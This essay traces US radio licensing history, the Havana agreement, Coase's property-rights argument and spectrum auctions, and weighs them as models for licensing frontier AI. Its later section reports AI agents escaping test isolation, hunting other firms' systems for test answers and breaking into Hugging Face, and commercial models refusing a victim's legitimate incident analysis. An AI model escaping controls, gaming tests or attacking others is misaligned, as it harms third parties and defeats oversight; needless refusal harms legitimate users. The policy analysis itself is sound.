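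Congress put the requirement into the Communications Act that June. Anyone in the United States who wanted to send programs to a foreign station that Americans could regularly receive now needed a permit, and the agency had to judge applications by the public-interest standard. The rule also covered recordings made for these stations. Ordinary program exchanges with Canada could continue with the agency's approval.

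The Senate's version had exempted programs that an American station broadcast at the same time. Sykes feared that Brinkley and others would buy time on small stations near the border to qualify, and that the commission would then have to hold a hearing whenever one of those stations sought renewal. The House Committee on Merchant Marine, Radio, and Fisheries removed the exemption.

Sykes knew that a broadcaster could still cross the river and speak from a studio in Mexico. He claimed only that the law would make things "very much harder" for these stations and discourage new ones, as he told senators. The law did nothing about interference from a station that produced its programs in Mexico.

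Mexico closed XER in 1934, over unpaid taxes according to Mexico News Daily, but Brinkley returned to the air the next year with XERA. The newspaper gives XERA's power as a million watts, twice the highest figure the House committee had reported. In July 1935, the State Department was still sending messages to its ambassador in Mexico about interference (U.S. State Department's *Representations respecting interference with radio stations in the United States*).

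### The Havana agreement

The United States, Canada, Mexico, Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Haiti signed the North American Regional Broadcasting Agreement in Havana on December 13, 1937. *The Havana Treaty of 1937*, on broadcasting-history.ca, explains that agreements between pairs of countries had not worked because nighttime interference could cover the whole continent.

The agreement gave Mexico and Canada six clear channels each, and Cuba one, on which no other country could have a dominant station. Mexico gained the most, since it had started with none. Canada now had its channels by treaty and could also share some clear channels with American stations. The United States kept a large share of the clear channels and expected Mexico to get rid of the high-powered border stations in return.

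The negotiators added ten channels at the top of the band, from 1510 to 1600 kHz, for a total of 106. They also moved groups of stations up the dial by different amounts, which opened gaps between the groups. Stations from 740 to 780 kHz moved up by 10, for example, and those from 790 to 830 moved up by 20. The first group now ended at 790 and the second began at 810, so Mexico could have 800. Several other channels became available in much the same way:

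| Stations previously on (kHz) | Moved up by (kHz) | Channel opened just below their new positions (kHz) | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 to 780 | 10 | 740 | Canada |
| 790 to 830 | 20 | 800 | Mexico |
| 850 to 870 | 20 | 860 | Canada |
| 880 to 970 | 30 | 900 | Mexico |
| 1200 to 1450 | 30 | 1220 | Mexico |

Better equipment also let two distant high-power stations use one clear channel at night. The 1927 regulations had forbidden interference with other countries' services without saying how much interference counted. The Havana agreement defined "objectionable interference" as an unwanted signal that exceeded a set strength at a specified boundary for at least 10 percent of the time (U.S. Statutes at Large's *North American Regional Broadcasting* (1937)). Engineers could use this test to work out whether two stations could share a channel.

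The agreement could not take effect until the four largest signatories had ratified it. Cuba did so within days, the United States and Canada in 1938, and Mexico in December 1939. Engineers met in Washington in January 1941 to coordinate the new assignments.

According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Seventh Annual Report* (1941), 802 of the 893 American stations changed frequency at 3 a.m. Eastern time on March 29, 1941. Stations that had shared a channel mostly moved together, so the change created few new conflicts among them. Some stations had to broadcast at reduced power at night until they could adjust their directional antennas. The FCC reported that reception improved mainly where foreign stations had interfered.

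### What happened to the border stations

Early in 1941 the FCC said that the agreement had "no provision for continued operation" of high-powered stations just across the Mexican border, as Broadcasting (1941) reported. A news story the day before the change predicted that these stations would have to leave the air (Papers Past's *Changed Wavelengths*).

That prediction was too sweeping. XELO, in Ciudad Juárez across from El Paso, got 800 kHz, one of Mexico's new clear channels, and later had a license for 150 kilowatts. In 1947 XERF opened in Brinkley's old base, by then called Ciudad Acuña, on another channel the agreement gave Mexico. Americans could hear powerful Mexican border stations into the 1970s.

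The United States had objected to both the interference and the programs. A Mexican station with its own clear channel caused much less interference, but it could still broadcast programs that American regulators would not have allowed. The agreement therefore did much more to reduce interference than to stop people from using Mexican stations to get around the refusal of an American license.

### Why Mexico agreed

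The order of events suggests that Mexico cooperated because it received a share of the channels. Mexico itself had called the 1933 conference, but the talks failed over how many clear channels it would get. Neither the 1934 law nor American protests closed the border stations for good. Mexico later accepted limits on its stations in a treaty that gave it six clear channels. Until then, it had little reason to protect an arrangement that excluded it, and it could profit by taking in broadcasters the United States had refused. A country that licensed frontier AI developers would face the same problem if governments outside an agreement welcomed the companies it turned away.

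But giving Mexico a share of the channels had also become easier for the United States. By 1941 directional antennas often let two powerful stations share a clear channel at night, and nearly a quarter of American stations used them, up from 14 percent a year earlier. The ten extra channels helped too. With 1920s equipment, American stations and their rural listeners would have had to give up much more for Mexico to get six clear channels.

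The countries also had to keep renegotiating. When the agreement was due to expire in 1946, Cuba won the right to share ten clear channels, five of them American, three Canadian and two Mexican. Talks on a longer-term replacement were difficult, largely because of Mexican objections. Mexico withdrew before the other countries signed one in 1950, and made a separate agreement with the United States in 1957.

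## Could property rights or auctions have done the job instead?

In November 1926 an Illinois judge ruled that a radio station could keep a rival away from its frequency because it had been there first. Three weeks later, a federal resolution required every license applicant to waive such claims against the government. In the 1950s Leo Herzel and Ronald Coase argued that the government should sell frequencies rather than pick the worthiest applicants. Congress allowed auctions in 1993, mainly for mobile phone services, and they have since raised more than $230 billion. Officials still decide what the auctioned licenses allow.

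### *Oak Leaves* and the right of the first user

The Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, broadcast on 990 kHz. In September 1926, after Hoover had stopped enforcing his assignments, another Chicago station moved to within 40 kHz of it, and the Tribune sued in the Cook County circuit court. In the case, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, whose ruling Hazlett quotes at length, the Tribune argued that stations within 100 miles of each other had to be at least 50 kHz apart. The other station answered that a 40 kHz gap prevented most interference and blamed the rest on listeners' poor receivers. It also denied that anyone could have private control of a wavelength.

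Judge Francis Wilson issued a temporary injunction in October and on November 17 refused to lift it. He had no earlier radio case to follow, so he looked at other rights that people acquire through use. A business that has made a name or sign familiar to its customers, for example, can stop competitors from using it. He also drew on the law of water rights. WGN had spent money on its station and taught the public where to find it on the dial, and Wilson concluded that "priority of time creates a superiority in right". He ordered the other station to stay at least 50 kHz from WGN's frequency until a final hearing.

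This was a priority-in-use right, a legal claim to a frequency based on having used it first. Broadcasters already behaved as if they had such rights. When AT&T sold its New York station, WEAF, to RCA in 1926 for $1 million, $200,000 was for the physical equipment and the rest was for the channel. In Washington, WRC and WCAP shared a wavelength and worked out their own schedule, until WRC bought WCAP's airtime. The Commerce Department went along with station sales by giving the buyer the seller's license.

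The magazine *Radio Broadcast* welcomed the ruling, and other stations soon brought similar suits. Stephen Davis, the Commerce Department's solicitor, thought a higher court could protect stations from wavelength pirates by following the ruling. But Wilson was a trial judge, and his temporary order concerned two stations in the same city. At night, a whistle on WGN's channel could come from a station a thousand miles away, and an Illinois court probably could not have silenced a station in Texas. Courts in two states might also have awarded the same channel to different stations. First-use rights could have worked nationally only if the federal courts or Congress had adopted them.

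### The waiver of December 1926

Congress did the opposite. A joint resolution that Coolidge signed on December 8 limited broadcasting licenses to 90 days. It also required every applicant to waive, in writing, any claim against the United States to a wavelength based on an earlier license or use. The Radio Act, passed two months later, kept the waiver.

Hazlett argues that *Oak Leaves* set off this legislation, because Congress saw that courts were about to solve the interference problem without it. The dates seem to fit, but the idea of a waiver was older than the ruling. According to Moss and Fein, Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska proposed a similar disclaimer in early 1926. He told a hearing that he wanted any claims to surface "now, and not 25 years from now". The House and Senate radio bills both contained a version of the disclaimer.

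Moss and Fein also write that the two chambers rushed the resolution through because the session was ending and they had no time to reconcile their bills. That fits early July 1926 much better than December, when Congress had just returned. *Oak Leaves* may have made members more anxious to finish the legislation, but it cannot have given them the idea. The historian Hugh Aitken, whom Moss and Fein quote, took a middle position. He thought Hazlett's theory rested heavily on a single state court decision, but agreed that people in radio discussed the decision widely and that it could have shaped the industry.

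### Herzel and Coase

In 1951 Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, proposed that the FCC lease channels for a fixed period to the highest bidder. He reasoned that the public benefits most when channels go to the producers who can pay the most for them, and he doubted that officials would pick the same producers. Hazlett (1998) recounts in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* that Herzel got the idea from Abba Lerner's *The Economics of Control*, a book that proposed a form of market socialism. Coase had at first assumed that Chicago's free-market economists had influenced Herzel.

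Coase, a British economist then studying American broadcasting, liked the proposal but saw a difficulty. Using one frequency affects the use of neighboring ones, and in a 1956 lecture he feared that this might require a single landlord for all of them, presumably the FCC. By 1959 he thought he had an answer, which he published in the article "The Federal Communications Commission".

The Supreme Court had justified licensing in 1943 by pointing out that there were not enough frequencies for everyone. Coase replied that almost everything people use is scarce, and that prices normally determine who gets it. He asked readers to imagine a field where one person plants a crop, a second builds a house over it, and a third tears down the house to make a parking lot. He argued that the result would be chaos, but only because nobody owned the field. He thought the disorder of 1926 had the same cause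 and was not evidence against private enterprise, which cannot work until somebody defines the property rights.

*Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), a chapter from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favors free markets, explains that Coase wanted to get the most value out of the spectrum, and that some interference could be worth accepting for more broadcasting. The Federal Radio Commission had come close to the opposite view in 1928, when it put clear reception ahead of the number of stations.

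Coase drew his answer to the problem of neighboring frequencies from an English case of 1879. A doctor built a consulting room next to a confectioner's workshop, and the machinery disturbed his patients' examinations. The doctor won an injunction. Coase supposed that it would cost the doctor $200 to work somewhere else and the confectioner $100 to do without the machinery. If the confectioner had won instead, the doctor could have paid him $150 to stop. The machinery stops either way, so the judge's decision affects only who pays. This idea later became known as the Coase theorem.

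### A bargain between two stations

The same reasoning applies to radio. Suppose that stations A and B are on one channel and interfere with each other at night. With the channel to itself, A would make $100,000 a year from its evening programs, and B would make $60,000. If both broadcast, the whistles drive away so many listeners that each makes only $30,000. (These figures are invented.)

| Who has the right to the channel at night? | What happens | A's profit | B's profit | Total |
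|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A broadcasts alone | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| B | A pays B $80,000 for the right and broadcasts alone | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Nobody | Both broadcast | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

If A has the right, B will pay at most $60,000 for it, which is too little for A to sell. If B has the right, both gain from any price between $60,000 and $100,000, and the table uses the midpoint, $80,000. A ends up on the air in both cases. The initial choice still matters to the owners, because each is $80,000 a year better off if it gets the right.

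If nobody has the right, A could still offer B $50,000 to leave, and both would be better off. But a third station could start up on the channel the next day, and A would have paid for nothing. Stations were in roughly this position after July 1926.

### When the bargain fails

When B has the right, selling it to A increases their combined profit by $40,000. If the transaction costs (lawyers, travel and enforcement) are more than that, A and B will not make a deal.

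The costs grow quickly with the number of stations. If B were replaced by ten small stations in different states, each making $6,000 a year from the channel at night, together they would still gain by selling to A for anything over $60,000. But if each contract cost $5,000 to arrange, the ten contracts would cost $50,000 and use up the entire gain. Even if contracts were free, every owner would know that A needed all ten to agree. If each held out for $12,000, the total would be $120,000 and A would give up.

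Listeners add to the problem, because stations in the 1920s could not charge them. Suppose that B broadcasts in languages no other station uses, and that 50,000 people would each pay a dollar a year to keep it. A's listeners can hear similar programs elsewhere. B's evenings are then worth $110,000 to its owner and audience together, more than A's $100,000. But people could listen without paying, so B would probably never collect the money and would sell to A. The FRC faced a somewhat similar choice over the station that served immigrants in Gary.

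Coase acknowledged part of this problem. He wrote that when many people are involved, as with smoke from many chimneys, "the market may become too costly to operate", which strengthens the case for general regulations. Coase probably added this passage only after the economist Duncan Black wrote to him about a draft, according to *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?* (Medema, 2024). Black thought that group bargaining was hopelessly complicated and that different starting points could lead to different final owners.

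Coase still believed that most disputes over frequencies involved few parties. This was more plausible in 1959, when transmitters were precise, than in 1926, when any of the several stations on a channel could spoil reception for the others. Congress could have avoided many of the negotiations by creating clear channels before selling each one to a single buyer. But somebody would still have had to decide how many channels to clear and how far apart to put the other stations. Property rights could therefore have replaced the commission's judgments about programs much more easily than its engineering decisions.

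Other readers of Coase's draft worried about blackmail. David Cavers, a Harvard law professor, noted that a person with the right to cause a nuisance could threaten to do so to extract money. Aaron Director, who edited the journal that published the article, imagined "a whole industry" existing to produce vibrations. In radio, someone might build a cheap transmitter to get paid for turning it off. A first-use rule removes that incentive, since newcomers have no right to interfere, but it encourages people to rush onto empty channels merely to claim them. Coase conceded in a footnote that resources spent only on establishing a claim would be wasted.

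### Who would have owned the channels?

A first-use rule would have treated some small broadcasters better than the commission did. A college that had been on the air since 1922 would have had a right it could keep or sell. Under the Radio Act, the commission could end its license or move it to a few daytime hours without compensation. Hazlett mentions a compromise that a trade journal suggested in 1928, under which the surviving broadcasters would pay a license fee to compensate the stations that the commission closed.

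Latecomers would have done worse under property rights. In January 1926 the Commerce Department told the Chicago Federation of Labor that every frequency was taken. The Tribune had bought a Chicago station and its license for $50,000 in 1924. By 1926, according to Morris Ernst of the American Civil Liberties Union, the federation would have had to pay $250,000. An auction would have had much the same result for groups with little money, except that the public would have received the payment.

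### Did Congress choose licensing by mistake?

Coase thought lawmakers saw interference, honestly but mistakenly assumed that only regulation could prevent it, and never seriously considered using prices. In 1990, Hazlett argued from the historical record that they had understood that option perfectly well.

Hazlett has the stronger argument on this point. The question of whether wavelengths should go to private owners "according to priority of discovery and occupation" appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1924. Senators questioned Davis closely about the trade in licenses. Proposals to charge for channels also continued after the Radio Act. Hazlett lists a fee schedule based on power and hours, which the FRC itself proposed in 1929, and a fee bill that passed the House in 1932.

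Hazlett argues that licensing served both the established stations and the politicians. Stations received their channels free, and the commission largely respected the claims of the big ones. Stations had to accept public-interest duties, but in exchange the government kept out newcomers. Politicians gave up auction revenue, which they would have had to share with everyone else through the Treasury, but gained influence over broadcasters. Hazlett compares the system to an auction in which applicants bid with political support.

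It is not obvious why large stations would have wanted federal licensing after *Oak Leaves*, which offered them something closer to ownership. Hazlett argues that they wanted it because owning one channel does not stop anybody from opening a station on an empty one. The 1925 radio conference rejected a proposal to extend the broadcast band from 1500 to 2000 kHz, which would have made room for about 50 more channels. The FRC also refused to widen the band in April 1927.

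He also has good evidence about the politicians. Senator Dill, the Radio Act's main author in the Senate, wrote that "chaos in the air will be righted as a matter of business" and that he was more concerned about the future. He wanted the government to keep "complete and absolute control of the right to use the air". Representative Wallace White said after the act passed that Congress had feared the courts would recognize a right based on first use. But White also cited the need to reduce interference, so his statement only partly supports the theory.

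### What lawmakers said they feared

Moss and Fein agree that Congress knew about property rights, but think Congress had a respectable reason to reject them. The hearings and debates contain many warnings that a few companies might control what Americans heard. Senator James Couzens of Michigan asked Davis whether a buyer could monopolize Chicago by purchasing one station after another. Davis answered that there was no sign of it yet and that owners had no absolute right to transfer their licenses. Couzens was not reassured. He did not mind owners selling their equipment, but he objected to them charging for the government's permission to broadcast.

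In a 1926 debate, Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, other people could start new ones, but if it bought the radio stations, the public would be helpless because there was no room for more. Coase saw no important difference between the two industries, but Johnson thought radio was different because it combined scarce channels with enormous political influence. Moss and Fein add that a market in votes, like a market in channels, would give them to the people willing to pay the most, and hardly anyone thinks that is a good reason to allow it.

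They also point to the ban on foreign owners, which is hard to reconcile with Hazlett's argument. The ban reduced the number of possible buyers for a station, so broadcasters had little to gain from it financially.

The fear of monopoly was probably sincere, and it explains why Congress would not let anyone own a channel permanently, but not why Congress let officials choose stations partly by their programs. A limit on how many stations one company could own would have addressed Johnson's objection more directly, and Congress could have combined it with auctions or first-use rights. Congress set no such limit, and two networks soon supplied programs to nearly all the clear-channel stations.

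Congress passed the same broadcasting provisions again in 1934. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation ... in the 1934 Communications Act*, treats this as key evidence of what lawmakers intended, since they had seen the system at work for seven years. Passing the provisions twice does make an innocent mistake less likely. But lawmakers can come to accept a result they did not plan, especially once the companies that benefit from it are powerful.

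John objects to the idea that established broadcasters captured the regulator, though he attributes it to Coase rather than Hazlett. He argues that every major group with money in radio wanted regulation. He cites research by Moss and Jonathan Decker on radio set manufacturers, who benefited from the belief that the spectrum was limited. If stations had moved to new frequencies, existing sets could not have received them.

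Hazlett considers the narrow band one of the clearest signs of protectionism. He calls the argument about old sets "transparently false", since listeners who did not want to buy a new set could have kept using the old band. That holds only if their favorite stations would have stayed there. He also quotes a 1927 article that blamed the pressure for a wider band partly on "selfish set manufacturers", who presumably hoped to sell new receivers. The manufacturers may well have disagreed among themselves. Broad opposition to widening the band weakens the claim that large stations dictated the decision to keep it narrow, but those stations clearly benefited from it.

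John's account of the 1930s supports the other half of Hazlett's theory. He writes that the Roosevelt administration ultimately cared less about whether the spectrum was scarce than about whether broadcasters "rallied to the cause".

### From hearings to lotteries

The FCC invited Coase to testify in December 1959. According to Hazlett (2017), in *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90*, the first question was, "Tell us, Professor Coase, is this all a big joke?" Commissioner Glen Robinson raised the idea again in 1977, and two of his colleagues put the odds of an auction at about those of the Easter Bunny winning the Preakness, a horse race.

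Until the 1980s, the FCC chose between rival applicants at comparative hearings, much as the FRC had. Cellular telephones made this impractical. The agency had to award two licenses in each of 734 local markets, and hearings for the first 30 markets alone took from 1982 to 1984. Congress had allowed lotteries for nonbroadcast licenses in 1981, though it refused the FCC's request to hold auctions as well. The agency awarded the remaining 1,408 licenses by lottery.

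A lottery leaves no room for favoritism, but anyone can enter. Each applicant could enter once per market and had to show that it could finance and run a telephone system, but firms known as application mills sold the engineering plans and financial documents needed to do so. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or more than 280 for each license. Hazlett estimates that between $500 million and $1 billion was wasted on them. Winners could then sell their licenses, so resale determined who ran the networks, and the Treasury received nothing.

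### Auctions since 1993

Congress finally authorized auctions in the 1993 budget law, but only for new licenses and only for services with paying subscribers, which exempted radio and television stations. Hazlett sees this as support for his theory, because politicians gave up their discretion over telephones but kept it over programs. Congress also made the change because the Clinton administration wanted the revenue. In 1997 Congress extended auctions to most new commercial broadcast licenses, but stations still do not have to bid when they renew.

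The FCC held its first auction in July 1994. Over five days of bidding that began on July 25 and ran for 47 rounds, it sold ten nationwide licenses for paging and similar services for $617 million. Economists had designed a format in which bidding on all the licenses stays open until nobody wants to raise any bid. A company that needs several licenses to build a network can therefore switch to different ones as prices rise, but it may still win only some of the licenses it needs. The Fraser Institute describes later formats that reduce this risk by letting companies bid on combinations of licenses.

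The highest bidder cannot always pay. In an auction that ended in May 1996, the FCC gave small businesses easy credit, and some of the winners went bankrupt. The agency relaxed its payment schedule to avoid widespread defaults.

Auction receipts reached about $115 billion by early 2017 and more than $230 billion by 2023. One auction, which ended in 2021, raised about $81 billion from frequencies for 5G mobile service.

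The FCC's authority to hold auctions was always temporary, and it lapsed on March 9, 2023. Congress had failed to agree on an extension, largely because of a dispute over frequencies that the military uses. The FCC then decided that it could not issue licenses T-Mobile had already won, and Congress had to pass a law that December to release them. In July 2025, a budget law restored the auction authority until September 2034.

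### What an auction does not settle

Before the FCC can sell a license, it has to decide which frequencies to offer, where and for what purpose the holder may use them, and at what power. These conditions affect who bids and how much. In 2008 the FCC sold a large block of former television frequencies on the condition that the buyer let customers use any compatible device, and Verizon paid about $4.7 billion for it. Another block required the buyer to build a network shared with police and fire departments. The highest bid was less than half the minimum price, and the block went unsold.

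Likewise, an auction of licenses for frontier AI developers would show which companies expected to make the most money. The government would still have to decide what safety measures to require of the winners.

Much of the benefit of spectrum reform came from looser license conditions. Older licenses generally specified the service, the technology and even the business model. Since the 1990s the FCC has issued many "flexible-use" licenses, which let a mobile phone company change its services and equipment without asking permission. Hazlett considers this flexibility far more important than the auction revenue. When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, it needed an agreement with AT&T but did not have to ask the FCC for frequencies.

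Television stations have much less freedom. An owner cannot shut down a station and use its channel for mobile phones, even if that would be worth far more. The government needed an act of Congress and a complicated auction to move about a fifth of the television band to mobile use. In the auction, completed in 2017, it bought out some stations and sold their frequencies to other companies. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) examines why policy has stopped well short of the property rights Coase wanted.

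A broadcaster that pays the full market price for a station also gets no more protection against the FCC than one that received its license free. It still has to serve the public interest and apply for renewal. Auctions could have prevented some of the favoritism of 1928, when officials chose which stations got the best channels. They would not have helped Shuler, the Los Angeles preacher who lost his station over his broadcasts, unless the license he bought had also barred the commission from judging what he said.

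## Is the danger from frontier AI like radio interference?

Like a 1920s radio station, a frontier AI company can harm people who have no say in how it runs its systems. But AI has no physical limit on how many developers can operate safely, and its worst harms are still forecasts. The argument for licensing AI therefore has to rest on danger rather than scarcity. This makes the licensing of aircraft and nuclear reactors a closer model than broadcast licensing. Courts would probably also be stricter about speech restrictions in an AI license than they were about those in radio licenses.

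### The two harms compared

| | Radio interference in the 1920s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers? | Listeners, and the stations they wanted to hear | Mostly people and companies outside the developer |
| How soon does harm show? | At once, as a whistle | Sometimes within days, but the worst harms are forecasts |
| Is the number of safe operators limited? | Yes, by the number of channels | No |
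| Do the operators want a rule? | Most did, because they suffered from each other's signals | Some asked for one in 2023, but their support has varied |
| Can officials find violators? | Usually, because a station has to keep transmitting | Large training projects are hard to hide, but a copied model is not |

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, shows how one company's AI can harm another company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws and had tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got past these controls. They searched other companies' systems for answers to the test, broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data. No one had told them to do this. METR's *Brief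 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers who examined the evidence at OpenAI, also describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly but could not tell who was responsible. On July 16, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous agents running on an unknown model. OpenAI's security team traced the attack to the company's own agents on July 20, and OpenAI announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs and that its agents had reached other companies too.

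Damage done by an AI agent can be harder to trace than radio interference, because the agent can stop once the damage is done. A listener in 1927 might not have known which station was causing a whistle, but the station had to keep transmitting to cause interference, so an inspector could look for it the next evening. The station also announced its name to anyone close enough to hear.

### Could private bargains handle it?

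Bargaining over radio interference became impractical once many stations were involved. Bargaining over AI is harder, because the people at risk may not know they are at risk. Hugging Face could not have paid OpenAI to test its models more carefully, since it did not know the tests threatened it, and OpenAI could not have negotiated in advance with every company its agents might attack.

Lawsuits are another private remedy. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability. Five days after disclosing the attack, Hugging Face learned who had broken in, so a lawsuit was at least possible. Liability works less well if nobody can trace the agents, or if the damage is more than the developer can pay. A company worth $10 billion that caused $100 billion of damage could pay for a tenth of it at most,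 so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful.

Interference usually hurt both stations on a channel, so owners regularly saw why rules were useful. AI developers sometimes suffer from their own mistakes too. The agents also broke into OpenAI's research computers, and the company says it then delayed some training and strengthened its safeguards. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the developer would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

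### The case for a license, 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known request for AI licensing at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, he wanted the government to set up an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman answers, "We've been calling for this." Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency but thought some AI tools might need licenses.

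Altman wanted the licensing requirement to depend on what a model could do rather than on how much computing power it used. But The Washington Times (2023) reported that he hesitated when a senator asked which abilities worried him. A radio inspector, by contrast, could measure a station's frequency and power.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made the argument in more detail. They pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. Penalties after the fact might therefore come too late. They described two kinds of license:

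- A deployment license would allow a developer to release a model widely once it had shown that it met safety standards.
- A development license would apply earlier. It could require the developer to protect the model from theft and to assess the risks before each new round of training.

They thought controls at release might not be enough, because thieves could steal a model before then and companies often use new models internally first. But they wanted licenses only for the most dangerous AI, and warned that requiring them for 2023's models could be excessive.

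Smith (2024) suggested in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that the government could also license data centers. For example, Microsoft might need a license for a data center, while OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to release it.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of safety tests. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission before training. It would have to describe the model, predict how its abilities would grow, and agree to security measures. During training, the developer and the regulator would draw up a list of requirements and choose an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for its release.

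The Hugging Face break-in supports the case for starting license requirements before release. OpenAI says a research model it had never intended to release was mainly responsible, so a license required only for public release would not have covered it.

The AI industry's enthusiasm for regulation faded. In May 2025 Altman and three other executives urged the Senate to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Fortune (2025) called Altman's testimony "worlds away" from what he had said two years earlier. Broadcasters, by contrast, had kept asking for a law because they were losing listeners to interference every night.

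### Would a license enrich the leading developers?

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson objected to licensing within weeks of Altman's first testimony. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), they argued that an agency would tend to serve the companies it regulated, and that leading developers would gain from rules that raised their rivals' costs. They also doubted that one agency could have the right expertise, because AI has uses in every industry and judging its risks in policing takes different knowledge from judging them in music. They wanted each existing agency to handle the uses it already understood.

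This argument about expertise is stronger for ordinary uses of AI than for the dangers that licensing advocates had in mind. Stopping an agent from escaping a test, or keeping a model from being stolen, takes specialized skills that transport and drug regulators do not normally need.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, based his objection to AI licensing on radio licensing. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he wrote that FCC licenses had come to protect "the business interests of those fortunate enough" to hold them. License holders grew rich because nobody else could use their frequencies, and they used the resulting political power to weaken their public duties. He expected an AI license to be a similar "golden ticket".

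The history of radio supports Wheeler's description of broadcasting, but his comparison with AI is weaker. A radio license is valuable largely because it keeps everyone else off a channel, so the FRC had to choose among good stations. An AI agency could license every developer that met its standards without having to decide which served the public best.

Even if the government didn't limit the number of licenses, the cost of getting one could favor large companies. Suppose, for illustration, that approval cost $10 million per model. That would add 1 percent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but 20 percent to one that took $50 million. The government could exempt the cheaper model, but a company trying to catch up with the leaders would have to pay once its models outgrew the exemption. Waiting several months for approval would also hurt that company more than it would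 hurt a rival with products already on sale. Anderljung and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested subsidies for smaller developers.

Altman's change of position is weak evidence against the suspicion that he wanted licensing mainly to keep out competitors. If that had been his motive, he would have had reason to keep asking for it. But by May 2025 the Trump administration had come out against such regulation, so a request would probably have failed.

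### Models that anyone can download

Wheeler also doubted that the government could enforce a licensing requirement. The FCC uses vehicles with direction-finding equipment to locate unlicensed "pirate" radio stations. One station it shut down during his time there was just a laptop connected to a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He thought "pirate AI" would be similarly easy to set up, because anyone can run and modify an open-weight model for free.

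Unlicensed AI would probably be harder to detect than pirate radio. A station reveals its position whenever it broadcasts, but a person running a downloaded model on a private computer sends out no such signal. The developer also cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access. Anderljung and colleagues write that within a week users had posted the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on several websites.

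A license can still work before release, while the developer controls every copy. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are much easier to find than a single laptop. Salvador therefore recommends better ways to track large amounts of computing power. But a national license would not bind a foreign developer. The Mexican border stations raised a similar problem, though their signals weakened with distance, while a downloaded model works equally well everywhere.

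OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-weight ones, will soon match the abilities of the models behind the break-in. If so, licensing the most advanced American developers would cover only part of the danger. It could delay the spread of the newest abilities, but the delay would help mainly if companies used it to fix their security.

Restrictions on open-weight models could also hurt people defending against attacks. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the break-in with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

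### Drugs, aircraft or reactors?

Wheeler based his alternative on a different part of radio law, the FCC's technical standards for any device that gives off radio signals. The standards apply however many companies want to make such a device, and even the toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet them. Wheeler wanted an agency to set standards for the effects of all AI, including models from small developers. The FCC's technical standards are a better precedent for AI than broadcasting licenses because they don't depend on how many frequencies are available.

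But AI tests are much less reliable than measurements of a toy's signal. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was still in its infancy. AEI, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that developers cannot predict or eliminate their models' errors, so a government certificate would give at most a false sense of security. The July break-in happened during a test of what the models could do, so even testing needs safety rules.

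People most often compare AI licensing to drug approval. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavor, appearance and smell, but not whether it was toxic. It contained a poison used in antifreeze. Salvador recounts that more than 100 people died before the government recovered the remaining 234 gallons. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The case for checking an AI model in advance is stronger in one respect, because nobody can recover every copy once it is posted online.

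Thierer and Chilson reply that regulatory caution also causes deaths. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, they write that American regulators first approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. They cite estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. They add that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. That comparison overstates regulatory delay, because the drug figure includes years of research from discovery onward. Still, even a six-month review would take up a large part of a model's useful life.

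Drugs also differ from AI models in ways that better funding or faster reviews would not fix. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the product a regulator would approve is hard to define. A drug has a fixed formula and a stated use, while developers keep updating a model and customers build it into other software. The possible harms from AI are also so uncertain that nobody can assign them reliable probabilities.

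Salvador prefers to copy aircraft certification, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a type of plane after the manufacturer shows that the design meets each requirement. He notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out crashes abroad. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes, a model the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people.

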